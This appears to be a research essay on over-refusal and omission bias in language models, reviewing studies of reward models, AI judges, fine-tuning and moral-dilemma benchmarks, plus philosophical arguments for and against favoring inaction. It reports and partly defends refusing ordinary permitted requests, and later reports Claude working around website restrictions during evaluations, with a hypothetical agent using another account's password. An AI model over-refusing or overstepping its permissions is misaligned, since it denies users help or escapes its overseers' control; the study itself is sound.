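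The pairs also differ in ways that affect the percentages. Pasch's pairs include refusals matched against other refusals, while Zhang and colleagues compared refusals only with compliant responses. Their prompts came from people trying to provoke a model, while Arena's cover whatever users wanted to ask. Zhang and colleagues also left out pairs on which annotators agreed, which would include most of the clear cases for refusing.

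When both answers were refusals, the judge's verdict depended heavily on how they refused. Refusals that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, and lost 71%. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%, and those that prescribed some other solution won 74%. Refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65%, so a policy trained on these verdicts could learn to lecture people. That result is surprising if moralizing is part of what Arena users dislike, as Pasch suspects.

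### The effect of an apology

An AI judge may respond to the wording of a refusal rather than to the decision to refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges from five model families. They added an apology, such as a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond, to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. In one example, the apology comes before ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. They then asked each judge which version was safer, with a tie as the correct verdict.

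Nine of the 11 judges favored the apologetic version, by margins of 39 to 97 points (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses). GPT-4o's margin was 83 points. Of the other two judges, Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, and the smaller Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

The effect was much weaker when the two answers came from different models and differed in substance. Adding the apology to one model's answers then raised its win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 15, the largest shift, with GPT-4 Turbo. An apology therefore matters most when the answers are otherwise similar, as omission bias does in people. But the judges assessed only safety. A judge looking for the better answer overall might well mark down an apology followed by ten tweets, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the leniency in Pasch's data comes from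 apologetic wording.

A judge can agree with human raters and still rely on irrelevant features of an answer. If most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human ratings by labeling apologetic answers as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the least affected by irrelevant changes.

All the judges in Pasch's study and in this one date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Newer judges may be better at noticing that an apology changes nothing, but that wouldn't determine how they weigh safety against helpfulness. Rerunning Pasch's comparison with a current model would take little work because the Arena votes are public.

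A developer can also decide in advance how a judge treats refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to grade responses to harmless prompts from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a response that shuts down the conversation or scolds the user. The final reward averages this grade, which penalizes refusals, with the score from an ordinary reward model. A judge with those instructions would give very different verdicts from one told only to pick the better answer.

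### Reward models can exaggerate patterns in their data

A reward model might also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect with five features of answers (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), but not with refusal.

For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions so that one version had more of the feature but was otherwise as similar as possible to the other. Three people compared each pair, and four reward models scored it. On average, people slightly disfavored the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favored it (+0.36).

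All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the researchers could search it for the source of the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favored it 54.4% of the time, a much weaker preference than the reward models showed.

Part of the exaggeration comes from the way the researchers counted. A 54.4% preference corresponds to an advantage of about 0.18 in Bradley–Terry scores. A reward model that learned exactly this would score the jargon-heavy version higher in every pair that was otherwise equal, so the count would show a 100% preference. People's choices are noisier, which weakens their correlation with any feature. But the counting method can't explain why the two averages have opposite signs. The reward models also seem to have learned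 associations that don't hold when only one feature changes.

If the same happened with refusals, a reward model could favor them strongly even though its raters favored them only a little, or not at all. This is an inference from the five other features, of which vagueness is the closest to refusal. The reward models favored broad, unspecific answers much more than people did. Such answers still address the question, so a preference for them isn't a preference for refusing. But it does make the low ranking of partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!*, which used two reward models from the same Skywork family, harder to attribute to vagueness alone.

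Common benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a small bias toward refusals. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that call for a refusal and on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the right response is to comply. A reward model passes an item if it scores the correct response higher. Suppose a good answer to a harmless prompt deserves 3 points more than a refusal, and the model scores every refusal 0.4 points too high. The answer still scores 2.6 points higher, so the model passes. The bias would change the result only when the two responses deserve nearly equal scores, and benchmark designers have reason to leave out such pairs because a test needs clear right answers.

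### High scores for refusals without biased raters

A reward model may favor refusals because its raters followed their instructions exactly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI guidelines that told raters to give a perfect refusal of a prohibited request 7 points out of 7, and an answer containing prohibited content 1. A careful rater with no omission bias would give those refusals top marks. If the guidelines prohibit too much, the reward model learns to favor unwarranted refusals, and more careful rating makes the problem worse.

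When guidelines are vague, raters rely more on their own habits. Mu and colleagues mention raters who, when judging responses to self-harm prompts, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. Omission bias could enter the data in the same way, but so could many other habits.

Missing comparisons can do more damage than bad ones. When Mu and colleagues first trained a policy with human safety data, it refused every harmless prompt in their test set. They traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, which gave the reward model too few low-rated refusals to learn from. This happened even though the raters were experienced with the guidelines and had been told to collect varied responses.

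A reward model can learn to overrate refusals even when every label is correct. Suppose refusals win every comparison about making weapons, and every comparison about the history of weapons is between two helpful answers. These labels fit two rules equally well, one that favors refusing dangerous requests and another that favors refusing anything about weapons. A reward model that learns the second rule will score a refusal to discuss medieval swords too high.

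Mu and colleagues added the missing comparisons, and refusals fell but didn't disappear. In a blind evaluation by team members, the resulting policy answered 84.7% of harmless prompts, while a policy trained only on helpfulness answered 98.1%. The safety-trained policy gave no unsafe responses, compared with about 6% for the helpfulness-only policy. Human safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons, so a small amount can have a large effect. Rater bias could explain some of the remaining over-refusal, but the experiment can't show how much, because the safety data also supplied example answers for an earlier stage of training.

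A reward model can also lose information by reducing a whole answer to one number. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small models trained on safety preferences fell back on stock refusals. The larger model's average score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell from −2.65 before training to −12.23 afterwards. Its scores also varied less, as we would expect if it kept giving similar replies. The refusals added little safety, since GPT-4 judged the trained model safer than the original in only 60% of comparisons.

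Zhou and colleagues then used the same preference data to train a different kind of reward model, which rewrites a rejected answer into the preferred one. During policy training, each token that matches what the reward model would have written scores +1 until the first mismatch. After that, matches score 0 and further mismatches score −1. The policy can learn which words were the problem, not just that the whole answer was bad. With this feedback, the larger model's helpfulness score fell only to −4.03, and GPT-4 rated it safer than the original 81% of the time.

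The labels were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the stock refusals on their own. When the researchers added up the token scores into one number per answer, helpfulness fell to −8.22, which suggests that much of the benefit came from feedback on individual tokens. These experiments used helpfulness scores as a proxy and didn't report refusal rates. The preferences also concerned only safety, and a stock refusal is usually safe, so the ordinary reward model may have been scoring answers for what it was trained to reward, though badly.

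Some recent systems label refusals by rule instead of having a rater compare them with answers. In its safety preference data, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs safe answers to harmless prompts with refusals produced from templates, and marks every refusal as rejected. For harmful prompts, it marks the safe response as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. How a reward model trained on this data scores a refusal depends on the software that sorts safe from unsafe text, the mix of prompts, and the templates. It might learn to penalize the templates' wording but not refusals phrased differently.

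## Whether trained models favor inaction

Many of the models researchers have tested favor inaction in moral dilemmas, and the tendency seems to arise during fine-tuning. It is much less clear that this tendency comes from raters' omission bias. Some of the tests can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

### Models compared with people

In Study 1 of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States responded to the same 22 dilemmas. Nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. The other 13 set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, in situations such as medically assisted suicide.

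In dilemmas where self-interest was at stake, the models were more altruistic than people. In the other 13 dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and they preferred inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. A model that only followed rules would have favored acting whenever inaction broke one.

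Study 2, with 474 people, replicated the result and also found that most of the models were biased toward answering "no", while people were not. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call?" present the same choice. A model biased toward inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while a model biased toward "no" would answer "no" to both, and so advise staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

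Study 3 found both biases again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The preference for inaction was larger. In questions about helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping took any action. The models also helped about half the time when helping took action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. For example, helping your roommate takes action if you have to leave the call, but not if the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate. Averaged over both kinds of question, the models chose inaction about 75% of the time and people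 about 50%.

If choices follow a logistic rule like the Bradley–Terry formula, the models' preference for helping and their preference for inaction are each worth about 2.4 on the log-odds scale used earlier for raters. The two cancel when helping takes action, which gives an even split, and add up to 4.9 when it doesn't, so the models help 99.25% of the time. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over four models.

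### What fine-tuning contributes

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from: the base model, the version tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no", while the base model and Centaur showed neither.

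All three versions share the same early training, so the chatbot tuning is the likely cause of the bias. The base model's result is weaker evidence, because base models don't always answer questions reliably, and one that answered almost at random would look unbiased. Centaur is a better control because it was tuned to make choices like those of people in experiments.

Chatbot tuning usually includes example answers for the model to imitate, examples of refusing dangerous requests, and training on preferences between answers. Study 4 compared models without any of this tuning to a model with all of it, so any part of the tuning could be responsible. Raters' bias is one possible cause. If the starting model is neutral and training reaches the optimum, a 60–40 preference for inaction among raters would produce a lean of 2.4 at a KL coefficient of about 0.17, which is within the range researchers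 use. This calculation shows that a modest bias would be enough to produce the lean, but not that it did.

Some findings count against the idea that raters simply passed on their own biases. People showed little tendency to answer "no", so the models probably didn't learn that tendency by copying them. Dolan also reports that the models showed omission bias in the Reddit dilemmas but people did not. Centaur learned from human choices without picking up either bias. Raters could still have contributed to the models' biases, because people may reward a cautious answer from a chatbot even when they would act themselves.

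Raters could also have missed the problem. Someone who reads only "Do you leave the call?" may find "no" sensible, and so may someone who reads only "Do you stay on the call?" Only a person who sees both questions can notice that the answers are inconsistent. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are therefore not enough to detect such biases.

Safety examples in the training data may also lead models to favor inaction. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary questions with answers and 256 safety examples. A typical safety example has a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim made versions with only the refusal, only the explanation, or both, and kept the rest of the training the same. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests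 and with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each column covers two test sets.

| Safety examples in training | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
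| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

Removing the stock refusal from just 256 examples greatly reduced over-refusal and slightly increased compliance on one of the harmful sets. Moving the refusal from the start of the example to the end raised compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 60% on one set and from 41% to 54% on the other. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. The models' compliance fell when the examples had an explanation as well as a refusal, so explanations seem to help only if the refusal is removed.

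This is further evidence that over-refusal can arise without rater bias, but Kim and Kim measured refusals, not moral advice. A model that learns to begin with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" might also become more inclined to answer "no" in a dilemma, but they didn't test for that. Giving Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas to these fine-tuned models would be an easy test.

### The same decision with the default reversed

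*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias with 218 dilemmas, compared with 13 in Cheung and colleagues' study. Each dilemma comes in two mirrored frames. Both have the same possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first frame and the opposite outcome in the second.

In one dilemma, you hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured in the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for your word, and you decide whether to have them kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop them.

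Answering "yes" in the action frame and "no" in the omission frame consistently favors a quick death that ends the deer's suffering, while the reverse answers consistently favor keeping it alive. If a model answers "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the action frame and dies quickly in the omission frame, so the answers have only inaction in common. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

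Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection, MoralChoice, as mirrored pairs, which gave 657 usable pairs. A smaller model then answered each pair five times, applying a different moral theory each time, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 pairs in which at least one theory consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite.

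The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without explaining their reasoning, and saw the two frames in separate conversations. The table combines the eight models in the main experiment with five that Lee and colleagues added in an appendix.

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
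| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 (added) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat (added) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (added) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 (added) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
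| GPT-4o (added) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both frames 25% of the time and action in both equally often, so the gap between those two columns is more informative than the rate of inaction alone. Ten of the 13 models chose inaction in both frames more often than action in both. Gemini-2.0-Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o chose action in both more often, though only by about three points for Grok and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also one of the models in Cheung and colleagues' study, so the result for one set of dilemmas may not hold for another.

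Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family. The rate fell from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma, from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama, and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because they compared only three pairs of models and the training may have differed within each pair. All 13 models they tested are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

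These rates are higher than for moral dilemmas in general, because the selection favored dilemmas that bring out the bias. In a random sample from all 657 pairs, the eight main models chose inaction in both frames about 17% of the time, compared with 30% in the benchmark. The five added models averaged 7.5% in the random sample and 16.6% in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether the models are more biased than the people who rated their answers.

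Mirrored frames can also differ in more than the default outcome. In the omission frame, the friend has already decided to kill the deer, and you might think stopping someone needs a better reason than leaving them alone. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by never making the other person a superior, but a friend's judgement can still carry some weight.

### A preference for inaction or for the word "no"

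A more serious problem with OMIT is that "no" means inaction in both frames. A model that tended to answer "no", whatever the answer meant, would therefore score high for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found a tendency to answer "no" in most of their models, so the cause of that tendency matters.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold up. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026) adds that standard robustness tests rarely pair a question with its opposite, so they would miss a model that agrees with both.

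Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated why models answer this way. The study used 20 dilemmas, nearly all with story text from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and ran 1.35 million trials on ten models in 23 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model could reason. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an action may oppose the action, which is its stance. It may also be biased toward the word "no", toward whichever answer the prompt prints last, or toward a negative verdict, whatever word expresses it.

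Huang separated stance from the rest by asking the opposite question. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when endorsing it means saying "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing it means saying "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull toward "yes" = p₊ − p₋

If a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time, its stance is 0.1 and its pull is −0.7. That stance is close to neutral, but someone who asked only the first question would think the model firmly opposed the action.

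Huang then swapped the order of "yes" and "no" to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Huang also replaced the words with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which label meant yes, to isolate any preference for the verdict itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had the largest overall pull, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A pull toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a pull toward the last printed answer for −0.21. When the prompt printed "no" first, the two pulls opposed each other and the total was −0.49. With arbitrary labels, the model's preference for either verdict was about zero, so it had no general preference for rejecting things. The estimates for this model are less reliable than most because only 43% of the planned sets of yes–no questions had usable answers throughout.

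GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost the reverse profile. Its overall pull was only −0.08, which could be chance, but with arbitrary labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. This may be due more to the words "approve" and "oppose" than to the model, since someone who neither approves nor opposes can answer "no" to both questions. In a supplement, Huang rewrote the questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, asking directly about each of the two possible actions. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict then shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and none of the three estimates was clearly different from zero.

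These results are consistent with Cheung and colleagues' finding that models change their advice when a question is reworded, since nearly every configuration Huang tested had some bias from the form of the answer. But they undermine the idea that the bias is a single trait shared by all chatbots, a reluctance to endorse things. In some models the bias is mostly a reaction to a word and its position, and a few newer models lean slightly toward "yes". Huang didn't test any of the models from the 2025 study, so we can't say which component produced that study's results.

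Huang's main analysis scores the dilemmas by whether a model favors the better overall outcome or the moral rule, regardless of which option requires action, so it doesn't measure omission bias. The supplement allows a comparison of average ratings for five stories that appear in both an action version and an omission version. If the better outcome requires no action in the omission versions, as the labels suggest, a preference for inaction should raise the ratings for that outcome. The average rating was higher in the omission version for three stories and lower for the other two. Five stories are too few to settle the question, but they show no sign of a uniform preference for inaction when models rate options on a scale.

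In their later studies, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording as well as which option required action. A pull toward "no" makes inaction look more popular under one wording and less popular under the other, so averaging the two largely cancels the effect. OMIT's design doesn't cancel it, so some of the omission bias in the table above is probably a preference for the word "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" in both frames of 17.9% of OMIT's dilemmas and "yes" in both frames of only 0.5%, as we would expect from a model with the strong pull toward "no" that Huang found.

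Lee and colleagues could check this by adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" They could also replace the yes-or-no format with Huang's, in which models state a decision in their own words and two other models classify the answers. Huang's models chose one course of action 97.5% of the time, and the two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. Open-ended answers are also closer to how people use chatbots, since few users ask for a one-word answer to a moral problem.

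Both papers suggest that the biases are largest when a model has no firm stance. Huang found that the form of the question had little effect on dilemmas where a model's stance was firm and a large effect where it was close to neutral. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias increased with disagreement between the moral theories. Omission bias in people also seems to matter mostly in close cases, so this pattern alone can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular word.

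### Prompts that raise or lower the bias

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on their eight main models. One told the model to think step by step before answering. Another told it to state a general moral principle, without using the words "yes" or "no", and then apply it. A third asked for a tentative answer, the best argument against it, and a final answer. The last asked for a tentative answer, then had the model imagine the mirrored version of the dilemma before deciding. The table gives the averages.

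| Prompt | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the mirrored version | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

When the models thought step by step, they chose action in both frames as often as inaction in both, so they no longer leaned toward inaction on average. They were still inconsistent in 28% of dilemmas. Of the cases that had shown omission bias, about 52% became consistent, 34% still showed it, and 14% switched to action in both frames.

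The two prompts that backfired both ask for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model leans toward inaction when it is uncertain and then defends whatever it has already said. They think the better prompts work because the model considers moral principles before it commits to an answer. But the evidence for the role of principles is mixed. In the step-by-step responses, language about principles appeared in 61% of the cases where the model became consistent, 62% of those where it switched to action in both frames, and 45% of those that didn't change.

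The results would also make sense if reasoning weakens a pull toward the word "no". That would make inaction in both frames less common and action in both frames more common, as happened here. Huang found that reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero but didn't remove every kind of bias in every model.

Averages also hide how much Llama-3.1-8B's answers varied by prompt. It chose inaction in both frames 49% of the time when it answered directly, 90% when it had to state a principle first, and 96% when it had to imagine the mirrored version. The last two prompts share an answer format that the others don't use, so the small model may have been reacting to the format.

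### Tests of status quo bias

Inaction usually preserves the current state, but not in OMIT's omission frames, where doing nothing lets your friend kill the deer. A model that favored the current state would answer "no" in the action frame and "yes" in the omission frame, because both answers leave the deer alive. OMIT would count this pair as consistent, but Lee and colleagues report it together with the opposite consistent pair, "yes" then "no", so the published rates don't show whether models favored the current state. Even a separate figure would be ambiguous, because an objection to killing the deer would produce the same answers.

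Other researchers have tested status quo bias more directly. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, created 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used these tests for status quo bias, anchoring, sunk costs and base-rate neglect. They gave each question to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with and without the detail meant to trigger the bias. On a 0–100 scale, the detail shifted answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points, respectively.

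These figures pool all four biases, so they don't give the size of status quo bias alone. Larger effects in opposite directions could also have partly cancelled out in the average. Prompts that warned the models against mental shortcuts didn't help with this group of biases, and accuracy was 4.4% lower with the warnings than with prompts that encouraged the shortcuts. Warnings did help with other biases, such as a preference for the first option in a list.

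A version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question would be a cleaner test. To rule out omission bias, researchers would need to include cases in which keeping the current investment requires action.

### Refusals and agents in 2026

Providers' refusals affected 4.3% of Huang's trials, overwhelmingly in two dilemmas about veterinary care. The models rarely refused the other 18 dilemmas, which included assisted suicide and killing a tyrant. This suggests that the models are not generally reluctant to engage with difficult moral questions, although the prompts demanded an answer and the stories were well known.

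Refusals of the veterinary dilemmas varied widely by model. The three GPT models rated both dilemmas every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave no usable ratings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them without difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost every time in its default mode but never when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget, even though it typically used only about seven tokens of that budget. It started refusing these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection.

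A refusal that depends so much on a setting and a date may come from a safety filter around the model rather than from what the model learned from raters. Refusal rates also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of 121 responses marked as refusals were thoughtful answers that declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale.

These two dilemmas don't show how often current chatbots refuse ordinary requests. Neither do Kim and Kim's much higher rates, because they come from small models with deliberately limited training. A useful estimate would need a sample of everyday requests and a record of whether each refusal came from the model or a filter.

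Models that act on their own are evidence against a general tendency toward inaction. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most of these cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

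## When a preference for inaction is an error and when it is a value

Claude has worked around restrictions on real websites, which is more than most people would want a model to do. If an agent can finish a task only by evading a rule, stopping is usually better, and a rater who rewards it for stopping isn't making a mistake. A developer who wants to correct raters' preference for inaction therefore has to decide how much of it to keep.

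Microsoft included one such preference in a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, published in September 2026. The 37-page draft focuses on human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

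That rule is different from omission bias. Suppose a coding agent needs disk space but has no permission to delete the files taking it up. Under the rule, it should report the failure instead of using another account's password. Now suppose the agent has already started a script that will use the password at midnight unless the agent cancels it. The rule presumably requires the agent to cancel, which is an action. A model that had learned the rule would respect the restriction in both cases, while a model with omission bias would let the script run. But if all the training examples resemble the first case, raters who value human control and raters who just prefer inaction will give the same ratings, and the model could learn either preference.

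### Reasons to favor inaction

A model usually can't tell who is asking. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question will misuse the answer. Each honest user gains one unit of benefit from an answer, and each misuse does H units of harm that a refusal would have prevented. Answering is better on average only if H is below 999. H is probably below 999 for a question about picking locks, partly because burglars can learn the skill elsewhere, and probably far above it for a question about growing a dangerous virus. A rater who cares only about outcomes can therefore prefer a refusal even though nearly everyone who asks is honest.

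Some harms are also irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that whoever takes an irreversible step loses the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose a developer thinks that letting a model explain a new laboratory technique is equally likely to do 30 units of good or 20 units of harm, and expects to know which in a year. Nobody can take the explanation back once it spreads. Allowing it now is worth 5 units on average. Waiting, and then allowing it only if it proves safe, is worth 15 units minus whatever users lose during the year, so waiting is better only if they lose less than 10 units. The same argument doesn't justify a model's refusal to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, because the harm from waiting could be severe.

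The scale at which a model acts is, by itself, a weak reason to prefer refusing. When one model talks to millions of people, mistaken rules about what to answer and what to refuse both do widespread damage. Scale favors refusing mainly when attackers can search for a model's most permissive answer and share the method, or when one rare disaster would outweigh many small losses. People wrongly refused by one model may also find help elsewhere, though less easily if all the major models learn the same habit.

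Unlike these reasons, which all concern outcomes, the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm does not depend on outcomes. Warren Quinn defended it in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989) with a pair of cases that go back to Philippa Foot. In one, you can save five people from drowning or save one person somewhere else, and most people think you may save the five. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over somebody stuck in the road, and most people think you may not. In both cases, saving the five means that one person dies. Quinn explains the difference by arguing that people have a say over what others do to their bodies and lives, and that driving over someone overrides that say while failing to reach someone doesn't. If Quinn is right, a rater who judges a harmful answer more severely than an equally harmful refusal could be responding to a real moral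 difference.

James Rachels had argued the opposite in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but as he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and the man watches him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them. Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) explains that one such pair can't settle the question, because a factor can matter in some combinations of circumstances and not in others. If the distinction between doing and allowing matters more in some cases than others, representing raters' preference with the same b for every refusal would describe the value poorly, as well as the bias.

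Someone who accepts the distinction between acts and omissions for ordinary people might still not apply it to chatbots. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue swimmers, so we don't excuse letting one drown as a mere omission. A company that invites people to ask its chatbot about their health has arguably taken on a similar duty. The company also acts when it trains the model to refuse. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule make a related argument about governments, which always have some policy and so can't easily claim that they merely allowed the results.

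### What reversing the default can show

Critics usually reply to defenders of inaction that a preference can't be based on outcomes if it reverses when only the default changes. Somebody who answers "no" in both frames of the dilemma about the injured deer shows this reversal, because "no" favors a different outcome in each frame.

To see when this happens, let V_A and V_B be the values of the two outcomes, and let b be a constant that the person adds to whichever option involves doing nothing. The person acts only if acting improves the outcome by more than b. They therefore choose inaction in both frames whenever

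|V_A − V_B| < b

If a quick death is better by 1 and inaction is worth 2, the person does nothing in both frames. If inaction has no value (b = 0), the person can do nothing in both frames only if V_A and V_B are equal.

The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who defends the pattern by appealing to outcomes. Killing the deer is irreversible in both frames, so a person worried about irreversibility would stop the friend. Uncertainty and scale don't explain the pattern either, as long as the facts and stakes are the same in both frames.

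The reply doesn't defeat the doing/allowing view, because defenders of that view don't claim that only outcomes matter. They can agree that b is positive and say that it should be. A critic who treats the reversal as proof of an error assumes that the default makes no moral difference, which is the point in dispute.

But the doing/allowing view supports a preference for inaction only when acting would do harm. Leaving a phone call to help a roommate doesn't normally harm anyone, and staying on the call allows harm, so the view gives no reason to prefer staying. Yet the models that Cheung and colleagues tested also leaned toward inaction in everyday dilemmas like this one. Most defenders of the view also accept that a large enough benefit can justify doing some harm, so they wouldn't endorse a rater who prefers refusals regardless of the consequences.

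The view is also much weaker when one person bears both risks. Driving over someone to save five sacrifices that person for others. A parent who vaccinates a child exposes the child to a smaller risk to remove a larger one, and the child presumably has no objection to the better odds. Similarly, when an adult asks a chatbot about their own medication, a wrong answer and a refusal would both harm that adult, who has asked for the answer. Quinn's explanation gives a rater little reason to favor the refusal here, but much more reason when the harm would fall on somebody else, such as when a user wants help writing a scam message.

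### The reversal test

Reversing the default is a way to look for omission bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different test, for status quo bias, in *The Reversal Test* (2006). The test is to ask people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would too. If they say yes, they are committed to the view that the present level is about the best one available, and they need to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

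Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about medicines. Its safety team opposes cutting the rate to 5%, because more people would get wrong doses, and opposes raising it to 20%, because more people would go without help. The team could be right about both, but only if 10% is close to the best rate, which would be a surprising coincidence if nobody had chosen it. Developers don't set the KL coefficient β by working out how often a model should refuse, yet in the worked example with raters who prefer refusals 60–40, changing β from 0.2 to 0.1 raised refusals from 29% to 75%.

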